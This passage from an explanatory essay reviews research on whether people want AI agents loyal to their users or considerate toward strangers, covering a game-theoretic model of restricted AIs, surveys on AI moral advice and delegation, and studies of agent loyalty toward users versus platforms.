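| 20% | 20% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| One sixth | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When 40% of people are conditional cooperators, both groups earn more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, so the restricted AI helps everyone at first. But selfish people gain more, and Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more slowly becomes more common. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls to a sixth, at which point nobody wants the restricted AI. Without the restricted AI, the share would have stayed at 40%, with everyone defecting.

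Ao and Wu observe that this result resembles Hendrycks's prediction but follows almost the reverse logic. Hendrycks expects constraints to put an agent at a disadvantage because they remove options. In the model, people choose the restricted AI because it removes an option, and demand for it fades only as the population changes. A harm-minimising car has no such early appeal, because pedestrians cannot reward its owner for the restriction.

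The prediction that demand falls to zero assumes that preferences shift towards whichever have the highest payoff, and the model has no timescale for this shift. People's values probably change over years or generations, while AI companies replace their systems within months, so the prediction is a weak guide to the near future. The explanation of why people might want a restricted AI does not depend on this shift.

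Ao and Wu also test how visible and reliable the restriction has to be. If people can see only half the time which AI the other side is using, demand disappears once conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population instead of one sixth. If the restriction fails 10% of the time, however, demand lasts until their share falls to about 15.5%, slightly below one sixth, because other people still trust the AI and its user sometimes gets the chance to defect. A company might therefore attract more customers with a restriction that occasionally fails than with one that always holds.

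The most important change comes when people can refuse to deal with each other. Suppose each side sees the other's choice of AI and can walk away with a payoff of 1. One possible outcome is that everybody chooses the restricted AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't. A selfish person who switched to the unrestricted AI would find no partners and earn 1 instead of 3, so selfish people choose the restricted AI too. They then earn the same as conditional cooperators, who no longer decline.

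That outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Ao and Wu show that there are other outcomes in which selfish people still do better, and the model does not determine which will occur. Refusal also protects only the people in the deal, so two users of restricted agents could cooperate perfectly with each other while raising prices for everyone else.

An AI that cooperated only with agents bound in the same way would offer similar protection without anyone having to leave. Ao and Wu cite 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz in which players submit programs that can read each other and cooperate on that basis. The restricted AI in Ao and Wu's own model cannot make cooperation conditional, so it cooperates even with a user who is free to defect, and its own users lose out. A considerate agent that could set such conditions might keep its customers.

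### What people say they want from agents and advisers

The few surveys that ask about AI's moral behaviour do not show that people simply want ruthless agents. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read advice from either human or AI advisers on dilemmas such as whether to kill one person to save several. Across the studies, people were more averse to moral advice from AI than from humans, and especially averse to utilitarian advice from either. They also expected AI to be more utilitarian than humans. Even those who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more often than they would with a human adviser.

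In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that trust depends on people being comfortable with an AI's moral reasoning as well as on its accuracy. People might therefore distrust an agent that gave up its user's interests whenever strangers would gain more than the user lost. But distrusting utilitarian advice is different from wanting selfish advice. The non-utilitarian adviser in these dilemmas refuses to sacrifice someone for a greater good, a rule that limits what may be done to other people. A considerate agent that followed firm rules against lying or cheating might avoid this distrust.

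Cars may be a special case. Myers and Everett cite a 2019 study by Young and Monroe in which people had more trust in decision-makers who made the utilitarian choice in a self-driving car dilemma, although they trusted humans more than AI overall. If people judge the same principle differently in a car and in an adviser, results from one are an unreliable guide to the other.

People seem more comfortable with AI when it applies rules that someone else has already settled, such as by checking that a supplier obeys a ban on forced labour. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) found across five studies that consumers rated AI above humans in this role because they thought it had no ulterior motives. This advantage may not extend to an agent that negotiates for a user, because people know it is serving that user's interests.

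*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed what 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI language model should behave. Almost half (49%) asked for truthfulness, and no more than a quarter asked for any other value the paper looked for, including obedience. Some respondents wanted safety limits and others objected to them. The answers averaged about 40 words and reflect what came to mind first, and respondents were probably thinking of a chatbot rather than an agent. Those who asked for truthfulness may also have meant only that the AI should be honest with them, and might still be happy for it to bluff a seller.

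*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed survey about agents. It covered 45 tasks, from booking travel to getting emotional support, and had 289 American adults with experience of AI judge nine tasks each. People wanted to hand over more of a task when they trusted the agent and when they expected it to save them money. The second result fits the idea that users choose agents for what they gain, but it doesn't show that they would accept harm to others, because an agent can save money by finding a cheaper flight without hurting anyone.

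Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want agents to do much of the work while humans stay involved or keep the final say. In the written answers, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result, 66% asked it to help or work alongside them, and some asked for both. Only about 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. If most users don't check an agent's work, they may never find out how it treated other people.

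The survey also asked about loyalty, but in the sense of whether an agent might serve its provider's business goals instead of the user's needs. Researchers who build and test agents often have the same conflict in mind. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tests whether a personal agent serves its user when working through a platform whose aims differ from the user's. Among 17 models with downloadable weights, the more faithful agents were also the least intrusive. Agents had more difficulty with the platform's requests for data and the user's consent rules than with the way the platform ranked options.

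People can want an agent that resists a platform and still want it to treat strangers well. Someone may object both to an assistant that leaks their data to an advertiser and to one that cheats a small shop. A survey that finds strong demand for loyal agents could therefore be measuring distrust of technology companies.

Some work on loyalty does set the user against the other party. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes training agents to protect their users when others hold different information and may try to influence them. Its main prompt tells an agent to work out what the user wants, which outside information may be biased, which private facts to protect and what to share, then choose whatever best advances the user's long-term interests. None of the prompt's questions concerns harm to anyone else. The paper shows that developers can train agents to be loyal without also training them to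 be considerate. This loyalty still falls short of ruthlessness, since it is ordinary prudence not to tell a seller the most a user would pay.

None of these surveys asked people whether they would accept a smaller gain from their agent so that a stranger would lose less.
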